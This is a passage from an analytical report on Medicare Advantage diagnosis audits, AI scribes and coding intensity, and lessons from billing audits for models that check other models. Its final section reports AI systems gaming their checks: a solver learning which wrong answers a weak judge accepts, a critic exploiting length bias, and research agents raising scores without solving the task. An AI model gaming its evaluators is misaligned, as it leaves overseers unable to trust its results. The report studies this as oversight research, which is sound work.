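| Lower limit, extrapolated | 40,000 × $211 | About $8.5 million |
| Point estimate, extrapolated | 40,000 × $310 | $12.4 million |

Using the lower limit protects the insurer from a sample that happens to overstate the average. If the statistical assumptions hold, the limit will fall below the true average about 95 percent of the time. The inspector general's office uses the lower limit when recommending refunds from its own Medicare Advantage audits, and CMS uses it in its method for the 2018 audits.

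For the 2024 audits, CMS uses the lower limit only as a test. If the limit is above zero, the extrapolated overpayment is the full point estimate. In the example, the insurer would owe $12.4 million under the 2024 method and about $8.5 million under the 2018 one.

The change matters most for small samples. CMS sampled only 35 members per contract for 2018. With the same average and variation among members, a sample of 35 has a standard error of about $143, which lowers the lower limit to about $74 per member. The 2018 method would collect about $3 million, while the 2024 method would still collect $12.4 million. The 2024 method collects the right amount on average if the sampling is sound, but individual insurers bear more of the risk of a sample that overstates what they owe.

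For now, CMS plans to collect only the overpayments in the 2024 samples. In the example, the insurer would repay $62,000, or 0.5 percent of the estimated total, which is a weak deterrent against upcoding. CMS has reserved the right to collect extrapolated amounts later if the law permits.

### Whether errors in traditional Medicare should count

Insurers argue that full recovery would leave them underpaid. Medicare calculates the weight of each diagnosis from claims in traditional (fee-for-service) Medicare, and some of those claims also contain diagnoses that no chart supports. Avalere Health's *Overview and Implications of CMS’s Proposed Changes to MA RADV* describes the proposed remedy, a "fee-for-service adjuster" that would let insurers keep payments for unsupported diagnoses up to the rate found in traditional Medicare.

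Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare have a diabetes code. Ninety have the disease and each cost $1,000 a year more than people without it. The other ten have the code by mistake and cost nothing extra. The average extra cost is $900 per code, so Medicare pays private insurers $900 for each one.

A private insurer with the same mix of 90 correct codes and ten wrong ones receives $90,000, which equals the extra cost of its diabetic members. If an audit removes the ten wrong codes, the insurer receives $81,000 for the same patients. The calculation is sound, but it depends on how common the errors are in traditional Medicare and how they affect the weights. It also doesn't justify letting insurers keep money for errors above the traditional Medicare rate.

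CMS accepted the need for an adjuster in 2012. It reversed its position in a 2018 proposal, after its own study concluded that errors in traditional Medicare claims did not systematically reduce insurers' payments. Insurers disputed the study. CMS rejected the adjuster in its 2023 final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage*, which allowed extrapolation of audit findings from payment year 2018 onward. CMS expected the rule to recover $4.7 billion, according to American Action Forum's *CMS New RADV Rule*.

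Humana, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, sued. On September 25, 2025, a federal district court in Texas vacated the rule, so it no longer has legal effect. The court based its decision on how CMS made the rule, not on whether an adjuster was needed. An agency may change a proposal after public comment, but the final version must follow logically enough from the proposal that people had a fair chance to respond.

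The government appealed in November 2025, arguing that the 2018 proposal gave sufficient notice. America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), the insurers' trade group, told the appeals court that the public had no chance to comment on a new legal ground in the final rule. That ground was CMS's decision that "actuarial equivalence", the legal principle behind the insurers' argument for an adjuster, did not apply to RADV audits. The appeal was still pending when CMS issued its instructions for the 2024 audits in August 2026. Even if the government loses, the court may leave open whether full recovery underpays insurers.

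### Audits that run years behind

CMS has audited diagnoses since payment year 2007. As of January 2026, according to Ferraina, the 2007 audit was the last to have produced a significant recovery. Recoveries for 2011 to 2013 were due to begin "soon". The audits for payment year 2018, which cover visits in 2017, began in November 2024, and CMS expected the first results in mid-2026, according to its *PY2018 RADV Questions and Answers*.

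When an audit is long delayed, an insurer may have to find a note from a doctor who retired years ago, and under its 2018 instructions CMS does not accept a doctor's retirement or a lost record as an excuse. Some of the diagnoses that fail for lack of a record will therefore be real. Delay also benefits an insurer that has upcoded, since it can keep using the overpayment until CMS finishes the audit.

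In May 2025, CMS announced a plan to clear the backlog. It would audit every eligible contract and increase its staff of coders from about 40 to about 2,000. It also cut the number of records an insurer could submit for each audited HCC from five to two, and planned to use new technology to speed up the work. Insurers objected to the pace, and CMS restored the three-month period for submitting records to five months. The January 2026 memo confirms most of the plan but does not mention the 2,000 coders.

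Ferraina describes the new technology as an AI tool to support coders. Human coders will make every coding decision that could lead to an overpayment finding, and CMS will fully test the tool before using it. This protects insurers from losing money because of a software error. But the promise does not clearly require a human decision when the tool finds that a record supports a diagnosis. If CMS let the software confirm diagnoses alone, errors that benefit insurers would get the least human review.

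Human review may also add less than it appears to, because a coder who sees the tool's answer first may tend to agree with it. The hospital auditors of the 1980s taped over the original codes for this reason. CMS could measure the effect by having some coders review the same records without the tool.

The audits have sped up since the memo. CMS began the 2020 audits in March 2026 and the 2021 audits in May (CMS, 2026), and it is accepting records for the 2024 audits until February 5, 2027. It has prepared the audits so that it can extrapolate the results. But it had not decided whether to extrapolate for 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026), and it left the question open for 2024.

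On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed changes to RADV as part of a wider rule against fraud. The agency estimates that the changes could bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is nearly twice the total it had expected from the 2023 rule. The wider rule would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report providers they suspect of fraud, and CMS expects it to save $90 billion over a decade, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026).

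These are projections, and insurers may challenge the new rule as they did the last one. CMS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and has not set a date for a final version, according to EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026).

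## AI scribes and insurers' automated payment cuts

A Medicare Advantage insurer takes in more money when its members look sicker, but it also pays clinics and hospitals more for patients who look sicker, so it has good reason to question the codes they submit. Insurers now blame AI for rising coding intensity, and some automatically lower the visit levels that doctors bill. Hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker and that software records work doctors used to leave out. Either side can get the payment it wants without anyone finding out what happened during the visit, so their opposing interests don't guarantee an accurate record.

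### Billing after scribes arrive

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, a study in JAMA Network Open, addresses whether scribes raise billing, but not whether the higher bills are accurate. It covered 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. Of the physicians, 698 adopted a scribe. The researchers measured work in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare assigns to each service and converts into a fee. Adopters generated 1.81 more RVUs a week than non-adopters, an increase of 5.8 percent, according to UCSF. At 2025 Medicare rates, that comes to about $3,044 a year per physician.

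Adopters also handled 2.8 percent more visits, so they billed roughly 2.9 percent more per visit (1.058 / 1.028 ≈ 1.029). Extra visits therefore account for about half of the total increase. The other half could reflect higher codes for the same work, additional services or more complicated patients. A Jay Holmgren, the lead author, says it is unclear how much of the gain comes from additional services and how much from coding changes.

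Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups. UCSF takes this as a sign that the AI-drafted notes met insurers' standards, which is plausible. But it is weak evidence that the notes were accurate, because insurers pay most claims without reading the note.

Because the study had a comparison group, changes that affected every physician, such as new billing rules, cannot explain the result. But physicians volunteered for a scribe, and those who did may have differed from those who did not. For example, doctors who already planned to see more patients might have been keener to sign up. The result is therefore tentative evidence, from one health system, that scribes raise billing.

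Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* has a broader scope but a weaker design. Trilliant, a health data company, picked six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes. It then used insurance claims to track the share of office visits that these systems billed at level 4 or 5.

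| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The share rose at all six systems, but the analysis has no comparison group and gives no adoption dates, so it cannot show whether billing rose faster after the systems adopted AI scribes. In 2018, most of these systems' patients saw doctors who had never used a scribe of this kind. The rules for choosing a visit level also changed in 2021. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that level 4 visits by established patients grew from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits in physician offices generally between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise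 at the six systems would probably have happened without AI.

Riverside Health in Virginia reported an 11 percent rise in physicians' RVUs and 14 percent more risk-adjusting diagnoses per visit. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite these figures from the website of Abridge, Riverside's scribe vendor. They also cite a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Without a comparison group, readers cannot tell how much the scribe contributed to such changes in billing or documentation. Vendors are also unlikely to publicize results from customers whose revenue did not rise.

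In October 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, published *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, describes it as a plan for changing how the health system tests, covers, pays for and delivers AI. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that the institute concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising costs. One health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, or about $12,000 a year. This is four times the UCSF estimate, but UCSF used Medicare rates, and private insurers usually pay more.

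The institute also brought insurers, health systems and investors together in January. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board (2026) that all of them privately agreed "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity." The hospitals' agreement is useful evidence because they have little reason to concede the point. But higher coding intensity is not necessarily upcoding, and insurers and hospitals still disagree about whether the additional codes are justified.

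### The Blue Cross Blue Shield estimates

The largest dollar figures come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans. It published analyses in March and September 2026, and press accounts often mix up their totals.

The method behind the first appears in an issue brief by Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. The team used claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 from plans with about 62 million members. It counted a stay as complex if its diagnosis-related group (DRG) included a complication or another serious condition. It then calculated

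added spending = cost of the 2024–25 stays − cost of the same stays with the 2022–23 share of complex cases

If a simple stay costs $10,000 and a complex one $15,000, raising the complex share of 1,000 stays from 50 to 55 percent adds 50 × $5,000, or $250,000, in spending. The formula excludes price increases, but it does not distinguish sicker patients from more aggressive coding. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024 and that more intensive coding without additional care caused roughly a fifth of that rise.

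In the 10 percent of hospitals where the complex share grew most, it rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the others. The brief treats this difference as a sign that something changed at particular hospitals. That may be right, but any group chosen for its rapid growth will look unusual. These hospitals also started lower, so part of their rise may have been catching up.

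| Estimate | Spending it covers | Whose claims | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million | Maternity stays with one added diagnosis, postpartum anemia | Participating Blue Cross plans | April 2022 to March 2025, or "one year" |
| $663 million | Inpatient care | Blue Cross companies | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| At least $1.67 billion | Outpatient care | Blue Cross companies | April 2022 to March 2025 |
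| $942 million | Inpatient care | Blue Cross companies | 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 |

The first three estimates come from the March analysis. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's own documents differ on the period covered by the smallest, $22 million. The brief applies it to the whole analysis, while *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* applies it to a single year. The period for the next two estimates comes from HFMA (2026), the hospital finance association. Those two add up to the $2.3 billion in many headlines. Most of that total is the outpatient figure, but the brief covers only inpatient claims, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's web report gives no method for the outpatient figure.

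The $942 million figure comes from the September analysis, which Niasse (2026) describes in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. Secondary conditions, those other than the main reason for the stay, accounted for $653 million of it. The two inpatient estimates overlap in time and use different baselines, so their sum is not a valid total and the difference between them does not measure growth.

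None of these estimates measures the effect of AI directly. Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by how fast their coding changed, not by what software they used. They infer a role for AI from the timing, surveys of adoption and press releases. For the web report, the association examined hospitals known to use AI, then looked nationwide for others with similar billing patterns. At one hospital, a measure of complexity rose 6.7 percent after the hospital announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at others in the state. But if hospitals are counted as likely AI users because their billing rose, that rise can't also be used as evidence that AI increases billing.

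Claims about AI's role also grew stronger as the figures spread. The web report links the $1.67 billion to "more aggressive coding practices", without mentioning AI. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release on the same research says both sums "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. HFMA's summary says AI-enabled coding "drove" the whole $2.3 billion.

Particular hospitals' use of AI to find revenue is better documented. The brief lists vendors' announcements, and in one of them the vendor reports that AI chart review brings the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences $5.3 million a year in new revenue. These tools scan a patient's chart for billable conditions before the hospital sends the bill. They may affect inpatient payments more than scribes do, because a secondary diagnosis often comes from a test result that nobody discussed aloud.

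### When severity rises and treatment does not

The association argues that the added diagnoses are doubtful by comparing them with treatment, since sicker patients should receive more care. Wennberg and colleagues applied this test to anemia caused by blood loss during childbirth, measuring treatment by blood transfusions. They compared hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis grew by more than 30 percent with all other hospitals.

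| Hospitals | Stays with anemia coded, 2022 to 2025 | Stays with a transfusion, 2022 to 2025 | Anemia codes per transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in anemia codes | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 5 to about 10 |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% | About 7 to 7.5 |

The brief calls the transfusion rates relatively flat, but at the rapid-growth hospitals the rate rose by half, from a low base, while anemia codes tripled. A sudden wave of severe bleeding is therefore unlikely to explain most of the new codes.

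The last column, derived from the brief's figures, supports both sides. In 2022, the rapid-growth hospitals recorded fewer cases of anemia per transfusion than the others, as expected if they had been undercoding. If they had only caught up, they would have coded anemia in about 9 percent of stays by 2025. Catching up does not explain the remaining three percentage points or so. This rough calculation uses rounded rates and assumes that the other hospitals coded correctly.

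The test can distinguish sicker patients from changed coding, but it cannot show whether the new codes are accurate. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 women who give birth at a hospital have anemia, that ten of them need a transfusion, and that coders record only 40 of the 100. The hospital installs coding software, and recorded cases rise to 100 while transfusions stay at ten. The claims would look the same whether the software found the 60 women the coders missed or added the diagnosis to 60 women who never had anemia.

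Treatment can also change in ways that claims don't show. Doctors may treat mild anemia with iron or just repeat a blood test, and a hospital paid a fixed amount for the stay may not bill either separately. Doctors may also have become more reluctant to give transfusions. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that hospitals often record this type of anemia, especially after a cesarean delivery.

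Insurers can read patients' charts to resolve questions that claims data leave open. One Blue Cross plan audited charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of the women had the condition. The system may therefore have missed some real cases in 2022 and recorded far more false ones by 2024.

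This is much better evidence of inflated coding than the national totals, but it comes from a single system that the insurer chose because its growth was extreme. The insurer also ran the audit, and the brief does not give the number of charts reviewed or the criteria used. The audit did not establish whether software had suggested the diagnoses.

The September analysis used the same test on major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, hospitals' coding of partial intestinal blockages increased by 55 percent and of excess acid in the body by 33 percent, according to Niasse. Coded anemia rose too, but transfusions did not. A low blood count can be real without affecting the patient's care. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) quotes the association as writing that secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them well suited to detection by AI.

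An accurate code can also lead to an overpayment. Suppose the 40 women whom coders recorded each cost the hospital an extra $2,000, and the 60 they missed had milder anemia that cost $200 each. Once the hospital records all 100, the average extra cost falls to $920, but the insurer will keep paying $2,000 for each recorded case until someone recalculates the rate. Insurers can therefore have a legitimate complaint about cost even where they are wrong to call the coding false.

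### How hospitals and billing companies reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise to an aging population, more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. It adds that AI helps providers code accurately and that providers remain legally responsible for the codes. These trends are real and could explain a gradual national rise, but they are a poor explanation for a diagnosis after childbirth becoming eight times as common in two years at one hospital system.

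The fact sheet cites a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals' billing codes determine that index, and much of its rise in the 1980s came from changes in coding.

Billing companies counter that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the fault lies with the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Trilliant also thinks past undercoding is a likely explanation, and suggests that some doctors billed too low for fear of the False Claims Act. Weiner and colleagues provide independent support for the undercoding explanation, having found far more omissions than false statements in doctors' own notes. A perfectly accurate scribe would probably have raised some of those bills.

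Trilliant also argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But upcoding in the broader sense can happen without a conspiracy. If several health systems buy software that searches more thoroughly for missing diagnoses than for unsupported ones, their billing will rise together. The census of three scribes also found invented examinations, as well as plans recorded as completed, so scribes do not reliably follow the rules that Trilliant expects to constrain them.

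The association's vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, told reporters there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Both explanations can be true at the same hospital. How much each contributes matters most, but nobody can work that out from claims alone. Digital Health Insights similarly concludes that separating real from inflated complexity requires chart-by-chart analysis.

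### Automatic cuts to visit levels

Pearson says insurers can accept the higher cost, move expensive visits to a cheaper level, or lower the rates they pay providers. Cigna chose the second option, which insurers call downcoding. In October 2025, it began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. They report that Aetna Better Health, which runs Medicaid plans, conducts similar reviews.

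Dai and colleagues do not explain how Cigna selects the claims. The American Hospital Association says that insurers often apply automated rules to claims without reviewing the medical record, which leaves providers to appeal. It also says that insurers often reverse these cuts on appeal. Neither account shows that AI makes these decisions, since an automated rule could be as simple as "reduce level 4 visits for a sore throat." Gale (2026) reports in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* that insurers do use AI elsewhere in the process, to audit claims and issue denials.

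In the invented diabetes visit, the scribe's false line turned a level 3 visit into a level 4. An automated cut would correctly reduce the payment to level 3. But the insurer would cut another doctor's payment in the same way even if that doctor really had treated both conditions, because the two claims list the same diagnoses and code. If both doctors appealed and sent in their notes, both notes would support level 4, and the insurer should restore both payments, including the one based on the false line.

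Whether a provider recovers the money may depend mainly on the cost of appealing. Trilliant suggests that adjacent visit levels might differ by $10 to $40. Suppose the difference is $30 and an insurer cuts 100 level 4 claims to level 3, of which 80 were correct and 20 rest on false lines in the notes. A small practice that spends $40 of staff time on each appeal will not appeal, and will lose $2,400 it has earned. A large health system that can appeal for $5 will contest all 100 cuts and win, recovering the $2,400 along with $600 it has not earned. Nobody corrects the false notes in either case.

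A high rate of successful appeals is therefore hard to interpret. It shows that the insurer cut payments for many visits whose notes supported the code, which is a fair criticism of making cuts before reading the notes. But providers presumably appeal the claims they expect to win, and an insurer that reads only the note cannot tell whether the note is wrong.

### The coding arms race

Dai and colleagues expect these responses to reinforce one another. Health systems first adopt scribes to reduce their doctors' paperwork, and some find that fuller notes also bring in more money. As basic transcription becomes cheap (the company Doximity gives its scribe away), vendors compete on what their products do after transcription, including supporting higher billing codes. Ambience Healthcare, for example, told investors and customers in 2025 that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance."

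Insurers then tighten audits, lower visit levels and negotiate lower rates. In Medicare Advantage, the government similarly reduces risk scores. Early adopters' advantage shrinks, but providers without a scribe also receive the lower rates, which puts pressure on them to adopt one.

This can happen without anyone knowing whether the codes are right. For example, two clinics each bill an insurer $1 million a year. One adopts a scribe and bills 6 percent more for the same patients. To keep its total spending at $2 million, the insurer cuts its rates for both clinics by 2.9 percent.

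| | Clinic A receives | Clinic B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses a scribe | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only A uses a scribe | About $1,029,000 | About $971,000 |
| Both use a scribe | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Clinic B loses $29,000 without changing anything, and can recover it only by raising its own billing. Once it does, both clinics are back where they started, except that each now pays for a scribe. The insurer has controlled its spending without correcting any records, and the table would be the same whether A's extra codes were all true or all false.

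Real insurers rarely offset increases so precisely. In the meantime, Dai and colleagues expect taxpayers to bear the cost in Medicare Advantage, and employers and workers to bear it through higher premiums in private insurance. Vendors that keep their subscriptions gain most clearly. Large health systems have the staff to tune the software and defend their codes, but small practices and clinics that serve poor patients may adopt it late, miss the early gains and still face the lower rates.

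The prediction is plausible, and its first steps have happened, but Dai and colleagues base their view of where prices will settle on argument rather than measurement. They also acknowledge that the outcome could be better. Scribes reduce the time doctors spend on paperwork after hours, and recording a previously undocumented diagnosis may lead to earlier treatment.

Opposed interests can produce a correct result when each side has evidence and someone neutral decides between them. Here the hospital controls the record, and the insurer often sees only the claim. Neither side profits from accuracy itself. An insurer saves money by rejecting a true diagnosis as well as a false one, and a hospital earns nothing by deleting a false line that supports its bill. Neither has a financial reason to look for a missing allergy that does not affect the payment. If both use AI, they may dispute claims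 faster without correcting the errors in the note.

Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio of visits with the signed notes. In the diabetes visit, the audio would show that the line was false. It would also protect a doctor who had treated both conditions from an unfair cut. The paper also proposes that doctors actively review diagnoses and billing elements, with no option to accept them automatically. It calls on regulators to make insurers' rules for lowering claims transparent and open to appeal.

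Trilliant likewise argues that scribes create the evidence needed to check a disputed claim, but that is true only if someone keeps the recording. Dai and colleagues also list the audio audits among the duties of physicians and health systems, which have a financial interest in the result. Audio would help less with the inpatient diagnoses behind the Blue Cross estimates, because an auditor checking a coded anemia needs the patient's blood tests and treatment record.

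## What the audit record implies for models that check models

Researchers have tested most proposals for having models check other models in mathematics, code or general knowledge, where they have an answer key. Billing auditors seldom have one, and after four decades they know a lot about how checks fail without it. Their experience suggests asking what a checker sees besides the writer's own account, whether it gains from finding errors in both directions, whether anyone examines the work it passes, and whether the writer can adapt to it.

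### One model critiques another

In a critique scheme, one model produces an answer, a second describes its flaws, and a person or a third model uses that description to judge or improve the answer. Saunders and colleagues helped establish the idea in 2022 by showing that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticize.

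Elasky and colleagues' own experiment is the best recent test. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution and gave its reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its work without a critic present. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. Letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

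In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less on its own when it had a critic's opinion to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this drop in checking resembles the behavior of the hospital coders who accepted physicians' unsupported diagnoses.

The judge and critic in these tests could see the whole problem, whereas a critic of a clinical note would need the transcript to do so. The critic could also agree with the solver. A clinic that asked its critic only for diagnoses the note had missed would remove that option and turn the critique into an add-only review.

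Critics can also err toward rejecting correct work. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models reviewed 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one faulty in each pair, without running them. Together the models rejected correct designs 325 times and passed faulty ones 59 times. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of the faulty designs but gave the correct reason for only 41 percent of them. A clinic that judged such a critic only by the errors it caught would overrate it.

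A critic can be weaker than the writer and still help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model criticized the answers of a model nearly four times its size, which then revised them. On a test of following instructions, the larger model's score rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent. On hard science questions it rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent, and misleading critiques could erase the gain.

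Jin and colleagues also trained the larger model on the critiques, so the writing model adapted to the model that critiqued it. They first discarded any critique that had not led to a correct answer, which requires an answer key. A clinic would have to build that key from recordings. Without it, nobody would know which critiques had trained the scribe to write something false.

### Two models debate before a judge

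In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable models defend opposing answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

The most encouraging recent result comes from training a model through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the solver earned reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, and the two roles shared a fixed reward:

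critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained with the answer key. Debate recovered about 45 percent of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. The gain of two points is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

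The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long arguments. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

A critic rewarded for rejections benefits from unjustified ones as well as justified ones, much as an insurer saves money by rejecting true diagnoses along with false ones. The arrangement works only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

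People seem to manage this modestly well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. In the main one, participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, not far above the 50 percent that guessing would produce. It started low partly because, by design, about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

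Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though chance could explain that drop.

These judges had only the debaters' arguments to go on. In earlier experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could quote a passage hidden from the judge, and its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the judge the right evidence. In a long medical visit, a debater could help by pointing to the minute when the patient said that a specialist manages her diabetes. If neither debater has the recording, the judge is in no better position than an insurer deciding an appeal from the note alone. And if both debaters accept the false line about metformin, the judge will not hear it challenged.

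### A panel of judges

Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a panel of smaller, varied models could replace one large judge. Their panels did better across six datasets, but Kohli points out that they were compared with the average individual judge. Kohli's nine-judge panel did worse than its best member on two of three language datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate voting methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy the panel had lost through shared errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

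The best recent panels roughly match a good single judge. In Mahmud's hardware test, a majority vote of three models from different companies was right 97.4 percent of the time, the same as the best individual model. Asking one model repeatedly was less useful, because it returned the same verdict all five times for 93 to 94 percent of designs.

Discussion among judges helped when a panel mixed different models. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of seven judges, gave some of them false beliefs about the topic, and let them confer after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent on the mixed panels. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, though chance could explain that change. On those panels, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs.

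Billing audits suggest that what extra readers check matters more than how many there are. In RADV audits of Medicare Advantage diagnoses, the second coder reviews only the diagnoses the first rejected, so those the first accepted get no second check. A panel that discusses only flagged notes likewise never rereads the ones that passed. More readers also cannot supply evidence that the note lacks.

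The voting rule can make it easier or harder for notes to pass, even though panel members have no stake in the verdict. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the rule on a small set of cases with trusted answers. On eight collections of factual claims, their method chose a plain majority every time, so this step served mainly as a safeguard. A clinic would need to renew the cases regularly, because a scribe tuned against the panel could learn to make errors that most members miss.

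### A weaker model supervises a stronger one

Weak-to-strong supervision addresses a different problem, which is how to train a model that is already more capable than its supervisor. In the procedure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, mistakes included. They then train a large model on those labels. A second copy of the large model, trained on correct answers, shows how well the student could have done. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of success:

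gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that Burns and colleagues found a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap using labels from a GPT-2-level model.

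The highest recent figure is 0.97, from Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a test of judging which chatbot answer people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code.

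When the team tried another of the agents' leading methods on a production model, however, the improvement was half a point, within the range of chance. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. The agents could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, so in this case the writer had many chances to adapt to its checker.

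Weak supervision is also less reliable when the data changes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that a student often did worse than its supervisor when tested on data unlike its training data. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when they differed from their supervisors, presumably because each had learned things the other had not.

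The supervisor's mistakes matter most when they are consistent, because a student can learn to ignore scattered errors but may learn a consistent one as if it were correct. Suppose a health system trains a scribe on old notes that a smaller model has labeled good or bad. If the smaller model tends to label notes good when they list every chronic condition, the scribe may learn to list them all, whether or not the doctor dealt with them. No study has tested this with billing. A reviewer who compared the labels with recordings would catch the problem before training, but these experiments deliberately leave the labels uncorrected to simulate a future in which nobody can correct them.

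### Where the billing analogy holds

Billing fraud involves people who know that money is at stake, such as a hospital manager who can decide to inflate codes, fear a lawsuit and repay what the hospital owes. Because a model can do none of these things, penalties can work only on the companies that build it and the clinics that use it.

A model can exploit its judge without a motive to cheat. Kenton and colleagues' solver did so because training rewarded whatever the judge accepted. The direction of errors is informative for software too. When an AI scribe's errors mostly raise payment, the cause could be its training data, the vendor's prompt or the clinic's settings.

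Auditors can separate those causes far more easily with software. A clinic can rerun its scribe on the same recording with a different prompt, but nobody can repeat a hospital stay with a different coder. Retraining a coder improves one person's work, while a new prompt changes every later note, for better or worse, so delay is a more serious flaw. An audit as slow as RADV's would describe a scribe that the vendor had replaced years earlier.

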